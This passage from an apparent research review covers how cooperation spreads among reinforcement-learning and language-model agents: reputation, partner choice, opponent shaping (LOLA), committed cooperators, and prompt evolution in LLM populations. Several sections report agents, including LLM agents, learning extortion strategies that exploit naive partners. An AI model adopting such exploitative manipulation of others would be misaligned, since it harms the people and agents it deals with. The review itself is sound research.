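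A longer record is harder to fake, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each agent a public score that rose by 1 each time the agent cooperated and fell by 1 each time it defected. Populations of five Q-learners used these scores to pick partners for ten rounds at a time. After each round, agents could also give up some of their payoff to punish another agent, and punishing a defector raised the punisher's public score.

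When punishing a defector gave the punisher a net payoff of −3, agents did not learn to punish, and none of the populations came to cooperate, with or without partner choice. When the net payoff was 2, all of the populations came to cooperate. Partner choice and an accurate public reputation were therefore not enough to produce cooperation in this experiment. The runs lasted 2,000 episodes, which Dasgupta and Musolesi found sufficient for behaviour to settle. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had not yet started seeking out cooperators by episode 2,000, but the two set-ups differ too much for their episodes to be really comparable.

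### How rare the cooperators were

The populations that came to cooperate through partner choice had one thing in common. None of them began with nearly everyone defecting.

| Simulation | Agents | Starting policy | Cooperation with partner choice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 20 in the run shown in detail | Untrained | Most games after 15,000 episodes | Defection with random partners |
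| Leung and Turrini | 20 | Untrained | About 85% by 200,000 episodes | Defection with random partners |
| Leung and colleagues, on networks | 1,000 | Half cooperators, half defectors | Up to 100% | Defection with fixed links |
| Russell and colleagues | 20 | Untrained | About 75% after 5 million episodes | Defection with random partners |
| Leung and colleagues, with observers | 30 | Untrained | Over 90% from episode 17,000 | Over 40% at best from direct experience alone |

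Untrained agents do not yet favor either move, and under Boltzmann exploration an agent with equal estimates for both moves cooperates half the time. In the simulation with observers, the four possible strategies were about equally common during the first 1,000 episodes, so roughly half of the agents would cooperate with a cooperator.

Cooperation became much rarer once training began, and its later recovery is the most relevant evidence on how cooperation spreads when rare. Partner choice let a minority of agents keep cooperating while most were learning to defect, and later gave the defectors a reason to cooperate. But these cooperators remained from an earlier, more mixed population, like the slow learners that preserved reciprocity in Wolfe and Plotkin's model.

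A population that had settled completely on defection would be harder to shift toward cooperation. If all 20 of Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had learned to defect, they would still make about one cooperative move per round through exploration, and the others could all pick the agent that made it. But picking that agent would bring no benefit, because there would be no variance among the agents.

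Cooperators can also find each other easily in populations this small. If 20 agents all change partners at random every round, two particular cooperators meet after 19 rounds on average, or about one episode in Leung and Turrini's simulation. Among 1,000 agents, it would take 999 rounds. Once paired in that simulation, two agents stay together until one chooses to leave, even from one episode to the next, whereas the fixed-trait models break up pairs by chance.

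The records are also accurate, because observers never misremember a move and no agent can lie about what it saw. If reports were false or missing, rare cooperators would be harder to find, and defectors could be mistaken for cooperators more often.

None of these studies included a more direct test of invasion, in which agents would first train with random partners until all of them reliably defected. The experimenter would then let them choose partners, add one or two consistent cooperators, and compare the result with a population that could also choose partners but received no cooperators.

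## Rare agents that change what others learn

Suppose a few committed tit-for-tat players join a population of learners that have settled on defection. In a fixed-trait model, tit-for-tat can spread only by replacing other strategies, but learners can also change how they play. Tit-for-tat players return cooperation, so a learner that meets enough of them earns more by cooperating than by defecting, and it can discover this from its own rewards.

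Learners may therefore become cooperative even if the share of tit-for-tat players stays the same, and tit-for-tat players may earn more than anyone else even when no learner has a reason to cooperate.

### How many reciprocators it takes

Take a learner that can't tell tit-for-tat players from defectors and doesn't react to what its partner does. Each act of cooperation costs it c. If the partner plays tit-for-tat (probability x) and there is another round (probability w), the partner's response brings it b. Cooperating therefore pays if

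wbx > c, or x > c/(wb).

At b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, tit-for-tat players have to make up more than 37% of the population.

Tit-for-tat outearns always-defect once it makes up only 5.6% of the population, because it loses just 1 to a defector, while a learner that keeps cooperating loses 10. Both get 20 from a tit-for-tat partner. If 10% of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, tit-for-tat players average 1.1, defectors average 0.3, and an unconditional cooperator would average −7. An agent that copied successful players would switch to tit-for-tat, but this learner would keep defecting.

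The learner needs fewer reciprocators if it can recognise defectors. Suppose it cooperates with every partner until it knows which kind it has, and then defects against the defectors:

| Rounds needed to recognise a defector | Loss to each defector | Share of tit-for-tat players needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any |
| 1 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 19% |
| Never | 10 | 37% |

The first row requires a reliable reputation. In the second row, the learner itself plays tit-for-tat, so the two thresholds are the same. These figures compare complete strategies. A learner that changes its policy in small steps may need more reciprocators, as Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners did.

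*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) shows the effect in Q-learners with up to four tit-for-tat neighbours. Those with none preferred to defect in every situation, those with one began to cooperate in some, and those with two or more preferred to cooperate in all. So a learner can have a good reason to cooperate even when tit-for-tat players are rare in the population, as long as enough of them are among its own partners.

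### Taking a partner's learning into account

A tit-for-tat player follows the same rule whether or not its partner is learning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, a method that adjusts an agent's policy according to how its partner is likely to learn in response.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the agent's expected payoff when its own policy has parameters θ₁ and its partner's has parameters θ₂. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

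V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

Here V₂ is the partner's payoff and η is its learning rate. Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take if it were an ordinary learner, and this step depends on θ₁.

Suppose an agent in an endless repeated game cooperates 20% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. The partner cooperates 5% of the time, whatever the agent does. At b = 3 and c = 1, each extra cooperative move costs the partner 1 and brings back 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the partner learns to cooperate less. With η = 0.1, its next step takes it from 5% to 1%. The table compares the agent's payoffs per round if it keeps its reciprocity at 20% or raises it to 21%:

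| Agent's reciprocity | Payoff before the partner learns | Partner's cooperation after one step | Payoff after that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 1.0% | 0.028 |
| 21% | 0.1395 | 1.3% | 0.036 |

An ordinary learner compares the payoffs before its partner's learning step and lowers its reciprocity, while a LOLA learner compares them after that step and raises it. If the LOLA learner's reciprocity rises above a third, the partner starts to gain from cooperating more.

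LOLA makes no difference in a one-round donation game. The partner loses c by cooperating, whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot influence which way the partner learns. Like tit-for-tat, LOLA needs repeated play to make cooperation worthwhile for a partner.

LOLA also needs a model of how its partner learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2022 successor called M-FOS can influence a partner's learning without one. It treats a series of the partner's updates as one long task and learns by trial and error what earns reward over the whole series.

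Another later method, Advantage Alignment, also works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it as adding a term to the ordinary policy gradient for each of the other agents. This term multiplies how much better or worse than expected the agent has recently done by how much its current action helps the other agent. If the agent has done better than expected, it learns to help the others, and if it has done worse, it learns to harm them. This resembles reciprocity, but the agent responds to its own results and not directly to what a partner did.

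### Extortion

Influencing a partner's learning needn't lead to a fair outcome. For example, an agent might cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner loses 1 each time it cooperates and gets back 1.8 on average, so if it cares only about its own payoff, it should always cooperate. It then earns 0.8 per round, while the agent earns 2.4. This is an extortion strategy, of a kind that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, because it makes cooperating worthwhile for the partner but gives the agent most of the gain.

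Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents learn to influence what their partners learn. They call an agent naive if it learns as though its partner's policy were fixed. In one set of experiments, a naive agent played 20 ten-round episodes of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, updating its policy after each episode. Its learning-aware partner could remember the whole series and learned from the total reward. The learning-aware agent got the naive one to cooperate in the early episodes, then exploited it towards the end.

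Meulemans and colleagues then let two agents that had learned extortion play each other, and the agents became cooperative. The 60% strategy suggests why. Two agents using it soon stop cooperating, because neither cooperates after a defection and each sometimes defects after cooperation. But for every extra cooperative move, each would give up 1 and earn 1.8 in return, so both gain by cooperating more.

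Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents needed to train with both naive learners and each other to learn to cooperate. Playing against naive learners led them to stop always defecting and learn extortion, while playing against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation. In the version with 20 episodes, three-quarters of their partners were naive. In a simpler version that calculated payoffs exactly, learning-aware agents that started out cooperating only about 1% of the time learned to cooperate with each other. But their naive partners began with random strategies, so cooperation was not rare in the group as a whole. Groups containing only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

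This also helps explain when LOLA works. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking one or more ordinary learning steps from the partner's current policy. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA learners cooperated if they looked only a few steps ahead, because the simulated partner stayed close to the real one. When they looked 20 steps ahead, each adjusted to a simulated partner that had already learned to give in. Each tried to extort the other, and both got low payoffs.

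Whether a rare learning-aware agent does well depends on how much of its partners' learning it can influence. In these experiments, each naive learner adjusted its policy during a long series of games with one partner. If it instead learned from many random partners without recognising them, an occasional extortioner would hardly affect it. With b = 3, c = 1 and endless games, the learner would gain by cooperating only if more than 56% of its partners used the 60% strategy, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. The threshold is higher for extortioners because they give less back.

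A rare learning-aware agent, even where it succeeds, would mostly meet naive learners, so it would have little reason to give up extortion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same tendency in language-model agents, which learned to exploit opponents with several starting policies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Extortion makes the partners more cooperative and can leave them better off than mutual defection would, but it doesn't turn the extortioner into a full cooperator.

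### Learning within a game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got similar results without designating some agents as naive and others as learning-aware. They trained sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole game so far. These models can adapt to a partner during a game even though their parameters change only between games.

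Each model played 100-round games, half of them against another learning model and half against an agent with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. It was not told which kind of partner it had. The models learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard policy-gradient method and a new method in which a model predicts how a game will continue and favours the moves with the best predicted results.

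Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. They first trained a model only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt within the game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second model against it. The second model learned extortion, because the first still adapted during each game and could be led to cooperate on unfair terms. When two models that had learned extortion trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative, first within games and then through changes to their parameters.

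Models that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, and so did models that knew at the start of each game who their partner was. A model that doesn't know what kind of partner it has must watch how the partner behaves and adapt, which gives another learner a way to influence it. Knowing the partner lets the model adapt to the fixed strategies and simply defect against other learners. Recognising tit-for-tat players makes it easier for a learner to benefit from cooperating when those players already exist and it only has to find them, but here the learners have to become responsive to each other.

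The fixed strategies were drawn evenly from the whole range, so they cooperated about half the time on average, and some were strongly reciprocal. These experiments show how varied partners can lead learners to cooperate. They don't show whether a few cooperators could have the same effect in a population that nearly always defects.

### Influence in a large population

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* tested LOLA in populations of 200,000 agents that changed partners at random after every round. One of the games was the Stag Hunt, in which hunting a hare always gives a reward of 1, while hunting a stag gives a reward of s if the partner also hunts a stag and 0 otherwise. Hunting a stag is the better choice when the partner is likely to do the same, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

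At s = 1.8, a stag is worth hunting if the chance that a partner will join in is above 56%. The agents started out hunting stags about half the time on average, slightly below that level. A population of ordinary policy-gradient learners ended up hunting hares, and a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting stags. In mixed populations, LOLA learners got the ordinary learners to hunt stags too only if they made up more than 86% of the total. The required share of LOLA learners fell as s increased and reached zero at s = 2, where stags are worth hunting if half of the others hunt them.

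So a small group of LOLA learners could not raise the share of stag hunters enough for ordinary learners to turn to stags by themselves, even when the population was six percentage points short of that level. Random matching is a likely reason. A LOLA learner that makes its current partner more cooperative probably won't meet that partner again, so others get nearly all of the benefit. It may also get a lower payoff than ordinary learners in the meantime. When half of the population hunts stags, hunting a stag yields 0.9 on average and hunting a hare yields 1.

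Rare learning-aware agents would have even less influence in the one-round donation game, where LOLA works exactly like ordinary policy gradient. They have the best chance if each stays with the same partner long enough to affect what that partner learns and then benefit from the change.

### When evolution selects the learning rule

An agent's learning rule can be inherited. Each agent then keeps the same rule for life but changes its behaviour as it learns, and evolution favours the rules whose users earn the most.

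Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, simulated 500 players that each played 200 rounds against everyone else. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player tends to repeat its last move if its payoff was above its aspiration level, and to switch otherwise. Learners move this level towards the payoffs they receive, while non-learners keep it fixed. Players inherit their starting aspiration level and their learning rate, but not what their parents learned.

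All players started as non-learners that were content with any payoff and always defected, except for a 2% chance of a mistake on each move. Without learning, evolution could not get them to cooperate. Their aspirations could rise to about 2, but mutual defection would leave them dissatisfied only if their aspirations rose further, and the first mutant with a higher aspiration earned less than the others.

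Two learners can move from mutual defection to cooperation together. While they defect against each other, their aspirations both settle near 2. If one then cooperates by mistake, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The switches that follow over the next few rounds can raise both aspirations slightly above 2, so that mutual defection satisfies neither learner and both switch to cooperating. They then get 4 each and keep cooperating. With these payoffs, the learning rate has to be below about 0.18 for the pair to reach cooperation this way. At higher rates, the low payoffs pull the aspirations down too quickly.

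Among the defectors, learning rates rose first, followed by starting aspirations. Each evolutionary step changed one player. Over five runs, the average learning rate took a mean of about 26,000 steps to reach 0.1, and the average starting aspiration took a mean of about 376,000 to pass 2. By then, players could cooperate early in a game without having to learn to, and had in effect become win-stay, lose-shift players. When learning carried a moderate penalty, evolution then reduced the learning rate again.

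Tanabe and Masuda point out that a single learner among non-learning defectors gains no advantage, but two learners can cooperate with each other. Learning is similar to the secret handshake in this way, but the resulting cooperation is harder to exploit because learners stop cooperating when their payoffs fall.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish learning with fairness-mediated team learning, a rule that can gain an advantage even when only one agent uses it. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps any that raise its own payoff. Under fairness-mediated team learning, an agent mostly keeps changes that raise both players' combined payoff when they earn about the same, and gives more weight to reducing the gap when their payoffs differ.

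In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners that started with random strategies reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one of the two used the alternative rule, most runs ended in cooperation. When both players started out always defecting, two selfish learners never left mutual defection, while a mixed pair reliably did.

At first, both members of the mixed pair earn nothing, so the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. This lowers its own payoff, and it then starts to cooperate conditionally to keep the gap between their payoffs from growing. Once its cooperation depends strongly enough on what the selfish learner does, the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. Both goals are necessary. A learner that tried only to raise the total let its partner exploit it, while one that tried only to be fair often ended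 up with equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete under the replicator equation, using the payoffs that each pair reached after a certain number of learning steps:

| Learning steps per pair | Result when b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning wins |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start wins |
| More than about 60 | The fairness rule wins |

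When learning continued until strategies settled, the fairness rule spread from an initial frequency of 0.1%. It avoids the usual disadvantage of being rare because fair learners lead their partners to cooperate. A rare fair learner almost always has a selfish partner, and with enough time both end up cooperating. Most selfish learners are paired with each other and usually end up defecting. A fair learner's selfish partner also benefits, but very few selfish learners have such a partner when the fairness rule is rare.

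This result depends on pairs staying together while they learn. If partners changed after every game, the fair learner would lose payoff by teaching a selfish partner, and someone else would get the benefit. The result also depends on how soon selection takes place. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selection removes the fair learners before their partners have changed enough to make up for the losses from teaching them.

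McAvoy and colleagues also found evidence of a limit to extortion. They re-analysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against one of two computer programs, one generous and one extortionate. Against either program, people would have earned the most money by always cooperating. They cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one. This difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer. Extortion works on learners that care only about their own payoff, but many people seem unwilling to accept the unequal split it produces.

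### Committed cooperators

A committed minority, sometimes called zealots, keeps cooperating no matter how poorly it does. Its effect on other agents depends on whether they copy or learn, and on whether the minority cooperates with everyone or only with those who reciprocate.

Copiers may imitate unconditional cooperators, or zealots, even when the zealots earn less. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012) studied this in a one-round game where mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays T, and everything else pays 0. Let y be the number of zealots per ordinary player and s the intensity of selection, which is how strongly payoffs affect copying. Full cooperation among the ordinary players requires T to be below 1 + y/s. At T = 1.5, this takes more than 5 zealots per 100 ordinary players when selection is weak (s = 0.1) and more than 50 when s = 1. Fewer are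 needed under weak selection because ordinary players often copy zealots despite their lower payoffs, while zealots never copy defectors.

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) found that zealots had little effect in well-mixed prisoner's dilemmas, even when they made up as much as half the population. Stronger selection could explain the difference. In the one-round donation game at c = 1, under the copying rule of Glynatsi and colleagues, a 10% minority of zealots would lead everyone else to cooperate at a selection strength of β = 0.1, but only about 6% of the others at β = 1.

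Learners that respond to their own rewards have even less reason to follow unconditional cooperators, because a zealot gives b to everyone and a learner still saves c by defecting. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents on a network learned to exploit others programmed to always cooperate. Cooperation collapsed when agents could change none or only some of their links. When they could change all of them, cooperation declined after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered, because cooperators could cut off defectors. Cooperation depended less on learning to change links when the programmed agents played tit-for-tat, since they could already respond to defection by defecting.

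In repeated games with a known end, cooperation often breaks down as the end approaches. *SODE* (2026) cites work by Mao and colleagues (2017) showing that resilient cooperators, who keep cooperating when others might be tempted to stop, can limit this breakdown.

No experiment seems to have removed committed cooperators from a population of learners after cooperation has spread. The result would probably depend on what the learners had learned. Suppose 40% of a population plays tit-for-tat, and the other 60% have learned to cooperate with everyone. If the tit-for-tat players leave, no remaining player responds to defection, so each learner can raise its payoff by 1 per round by defecting, and cooperation should collapse. If the learners had learned tit-for-tat instead, cooperation could survive. But the two strategies look the same while everyone cooperates, so the difference would show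 only after the original tit-for-tat players left.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Meulemans and colleagues that removed a different kind of partner, naive learners. Agents needed naive learners to discover extortion, but two agents that had already discovered it went on to cooperate after the naive learners were gone.

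## Populations of language-model agents

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text before it plays a game, and much of that text is about how people deal with one another. A population of such agents therefore doesn't start from random policies. The initial rate of cooperation depends on this pretraining and on the agents' instructions.

Inheritance also differs because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change in the population experiments described here. Strategies spread instead through text, such as prompts or advice, or through users' choices of model. New behaviour often appears when a model rewrites a prompt or strategy for the next agent.

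### How instructions set the starting level

One sentence in a prompt can determine whether nearly all agents contribute or hardly any do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

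In the first set of games, all six players were copies of the same model. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing costs a player money and helps nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. Huynh and colleagues then replaced the moral wording with neutral wording and told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The average contributions at zero risk were:

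| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording, with the goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the change came mainly from stating the goal.

When language models contribute even though it helps nobody, that suggests a habit of contributing more than a willingness to help. Language models can also start out defecting, as most of those that Kundu and colleagues tested did when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

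Copies of one model with the same prompt resemble a uniform population, since each has about the same chance of cooperating. Giving them different prompts can turn them into a split population. Even if no agent cooperates, one sentence added to their input may be enough to make them cooperate, whereas a Q-learner that has learned to defect has to rediscover cooperation by trying it.

### Advice from survivors

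In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes published an early experiment on how cooperation evolves among language-model agents. The agents played a repeated donor game, in which giving can benefit the giver through reputation. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each one, the better-scoring half survived, and newcomers wrote their own strategies with advice from the survivors.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) summarise Vallinder and Hughes's results in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The first generation received no advice, so cooperation started at the level each model produced by itself. Vallinder and Hughes did not add a few cooperators to a population of defectors.

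Selection could explain the rise in cooperation, because the highest scorers survived and gave the advice. But the model that writes the newcomers' strategies might make them more generous no matter who survives. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out this effect, called mutation bias.

Rewriting alone could make cooperation common. Suppose half of the agents are replaced each generation, and each newcomer adopts a rewritten version of a survivor's strategy. Rewriting turns 20% of selfish strategies into cooperative ones and 10% of cooperative strategies into selfish ones. If survivors are chosen at random, regardless of payoff, cooperators that start at 5% of the population reach about 55% after ten generations and level off at two-thirds. With the two percentages swapped, they would level off at one-third, so a population that started above that would become less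 cooperative. Models that rewrite strategies differently could therefore produce opposite trends without any selection.

When a language model writes every newcomer's strategy, a small bias in those strategies adds up quickly. Biased mutation matters much less in most fixed-trait models because mutants are rare, often one birth in thousands.

### A market with and without selection

Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with this problem by running the same population without selection. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a long multiplication and subtraction problem. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt.

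Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and got 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers had no penalty, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it produced (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Sonnet was told to vary the prompt, but not what the market rewarded.

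In the neutral condition there was no money at all. Two agents, picked at random, left in each round, and the prompts for their replacements came from randomly picked parents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
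| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even without selection. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that rewriting may have favoured longer and more careful answers. Selection still made a difference, since accuracy ended significantly higher in the first market than without selection. However, the first row alone would make the whole 57-point rise look like an effect of selection.

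The control changes the conclusion about token use more clearly. In the market that punished wrong answers, token use rose significantly between the first and last rounds, but it did not end significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Selection may therefore not have caused the rise, which would look like adaptation without the control.

Subtracting the neutral result from the others would not give the exact effect of selection. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the market that punished wrong answers replaced 0.74 on average, so rewriting had more chances to change prompts in the neutral condition. The market that charged for tokens is easier to compare with the neutral condition because it replaced almost exactly two agents per round. In that market, selection clearly overcame any tendency towards longer answers.

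Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each prompt back to one of the 20 founders. When tokens cost money, the descendants of one founder took over the population in eight of ten runs. This never happened without selection. A line of prompts can therefore spread from an initial share of 5% if it does well enough.

However, these prompts were not cooperative. The agents solved problems separately, and the reward for using a prompt did not depend on how many other agents used it, so being rare was no disadvantage. The experiment is useful for cooperation research mainly because of its control.

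It also shows that selection for one trait can change another. When tokens cost money, selection favored shorter answers, which were usually less accurate, so accuracy collapsed even though nobody paid agents to give wrong answers. Cooperation could likewise rise or fall as a side effect of selection for another trait.

### Starting with eight aggressive agents out of twelve

Another way to avoid mutation bias is to have models write all the strategies before selection begins. In 2025, Richard Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turn them into computer programs.

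Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this work with four newer models, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models. In both replications, each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each style of prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

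Each population had 12 agents. Each agent had a fixed attitude and played a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude in each match. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to leave copies, and there were no mutations, so one attitude eventually took over. Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so the neutral baseline is known without simulation.

In the harder of two starting mixes, eight agents were aggressive, two were cooperative and two were neutral. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when models received a direct description of the game:

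| Model | No errors | Each move reversed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, two cooperative Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents took over in 47% of runs, compared with 17% expected by chance. The neutral agents cooperated with cooperative partners 99% of the time, so a third of the population was ready to cooperate. Cooperation was therefore less rare than the count of two cooperative agents implies, and the result is not a clear case of a cooperative minority spreading through an aggressive population.

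Most of the aggressive agents sometimes cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies cooperated about 30% of the time with cooperative partners. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that a cooperative agent earned an average payoff of 1.89 per round against an aggressive one, while aggressive agents averaged 1.00 against each other. Even a lone cooperator among aggressive agents would therefore have outscored them. The same was true for seven of the eight models in the replications, though sometimes by a very small margin.

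The exception was Qwen3-Max, whose strategies scored almost exactly what tit-for-tat and always-defect would score over 1,000 rounds. A cooperator averaged 0.999 per round against a defector, and two defectors averaged 1.000 each. But in games that long, tit-for-tat can spread in a large population when only about 0.05% of the agents play it.

Cooperative agents were again at a disadvantage when rare if the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative agents averaged 0.99 against aggressive ones, which averaged 1.29 against each other. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 1.17 and 1.54. In the condition without errors, these two cases also had the highest rates of aggressive takeover among the eight models in the replications, at 65% and 70%.

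Errors made aggressive takeovers more common for all eight newer models. Many cooperative strategies probably depend on reading a partner's moves correctly, as tit-for-tat does. Even so, when models received the direct description, only DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 did worse than the neutral baseline of 67%.

Differences between models could also come from how well they write code. In the first replication, each provider's own model turned its strategies into programs. In the second, GPT-5.4 Mini did this for all four Chinese models. As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 convert a tenth of the strategies instead. In populations that started with four agents of each kind, the switch changed the rate of aggressive takeover by at most 4 percentage points.

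### When users copy each other's models

People who use AI assistants may switch to whatever seems to work for others. Selection then acts on users' choices, so a model can become more common without anyone changing it.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users. Each user chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and gave it either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. The models had written their strategies in advance, 512 for each attitude in each game. A user who switched to a new combination of model and attitude received one of that combination's strategies at random.

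In each generation, users played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Players knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could not choose partners or single out a defector. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and β = 1, the probability of copying was always between 27% and 73%. A user's model and attitude each mutated with probability 0.25%.

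There were three games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest a stock that can run out if too many of them take a lot.

Users started with different models and attitudes. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. In the table, welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

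| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

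A Selfish user is as likely to mutate to Collective as a Collective user is to mutate to Selfish, so without selection each attitude would average 50% in the long run. In groups of 64, selection kept the Collective attitude far below 50%. Mutation changes the attitude of about one user per generation, so new Collective users kept appearing even when almost everyone was Selfish, but they did not take over.

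Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped in small groups. If 40% of users are Collective, about 1 in 40 groups of 4 consists only of Collective users, and such groups can do very well. A group of 64 practically never consists only of Collective users. But contributors also lose less in small groups. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 and only 3% in a group of 64, so it loses 0.5 per unit contributed in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from group selection.

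Huynh and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

How much a strategy cooperates depends on which model wrote it, as well as on whether its attitude is Collective or Selfish. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all possible histories of a short four-player game. In the public goods game, Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time if Claude wrote them and 39% if Gemini did. Gemini's Selfish strategies were more willing than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and groups made up only of these strategies still did well. A population can therefore become more Selfish and keep much of its cooperation if its users also switch to Gemini.

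### One newcomer from a different model

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. They had every pair of models play in groups of six, with one to five agents using the first model and the rest using the second. They used the payoffs to calculate the chance that a model would spread from a single agent to a whole population that had been using another model.

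In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units per round and nothing in the last round. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so the player that contributes least has the highest expected payoff, even if its low contributions make the group fail. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random.

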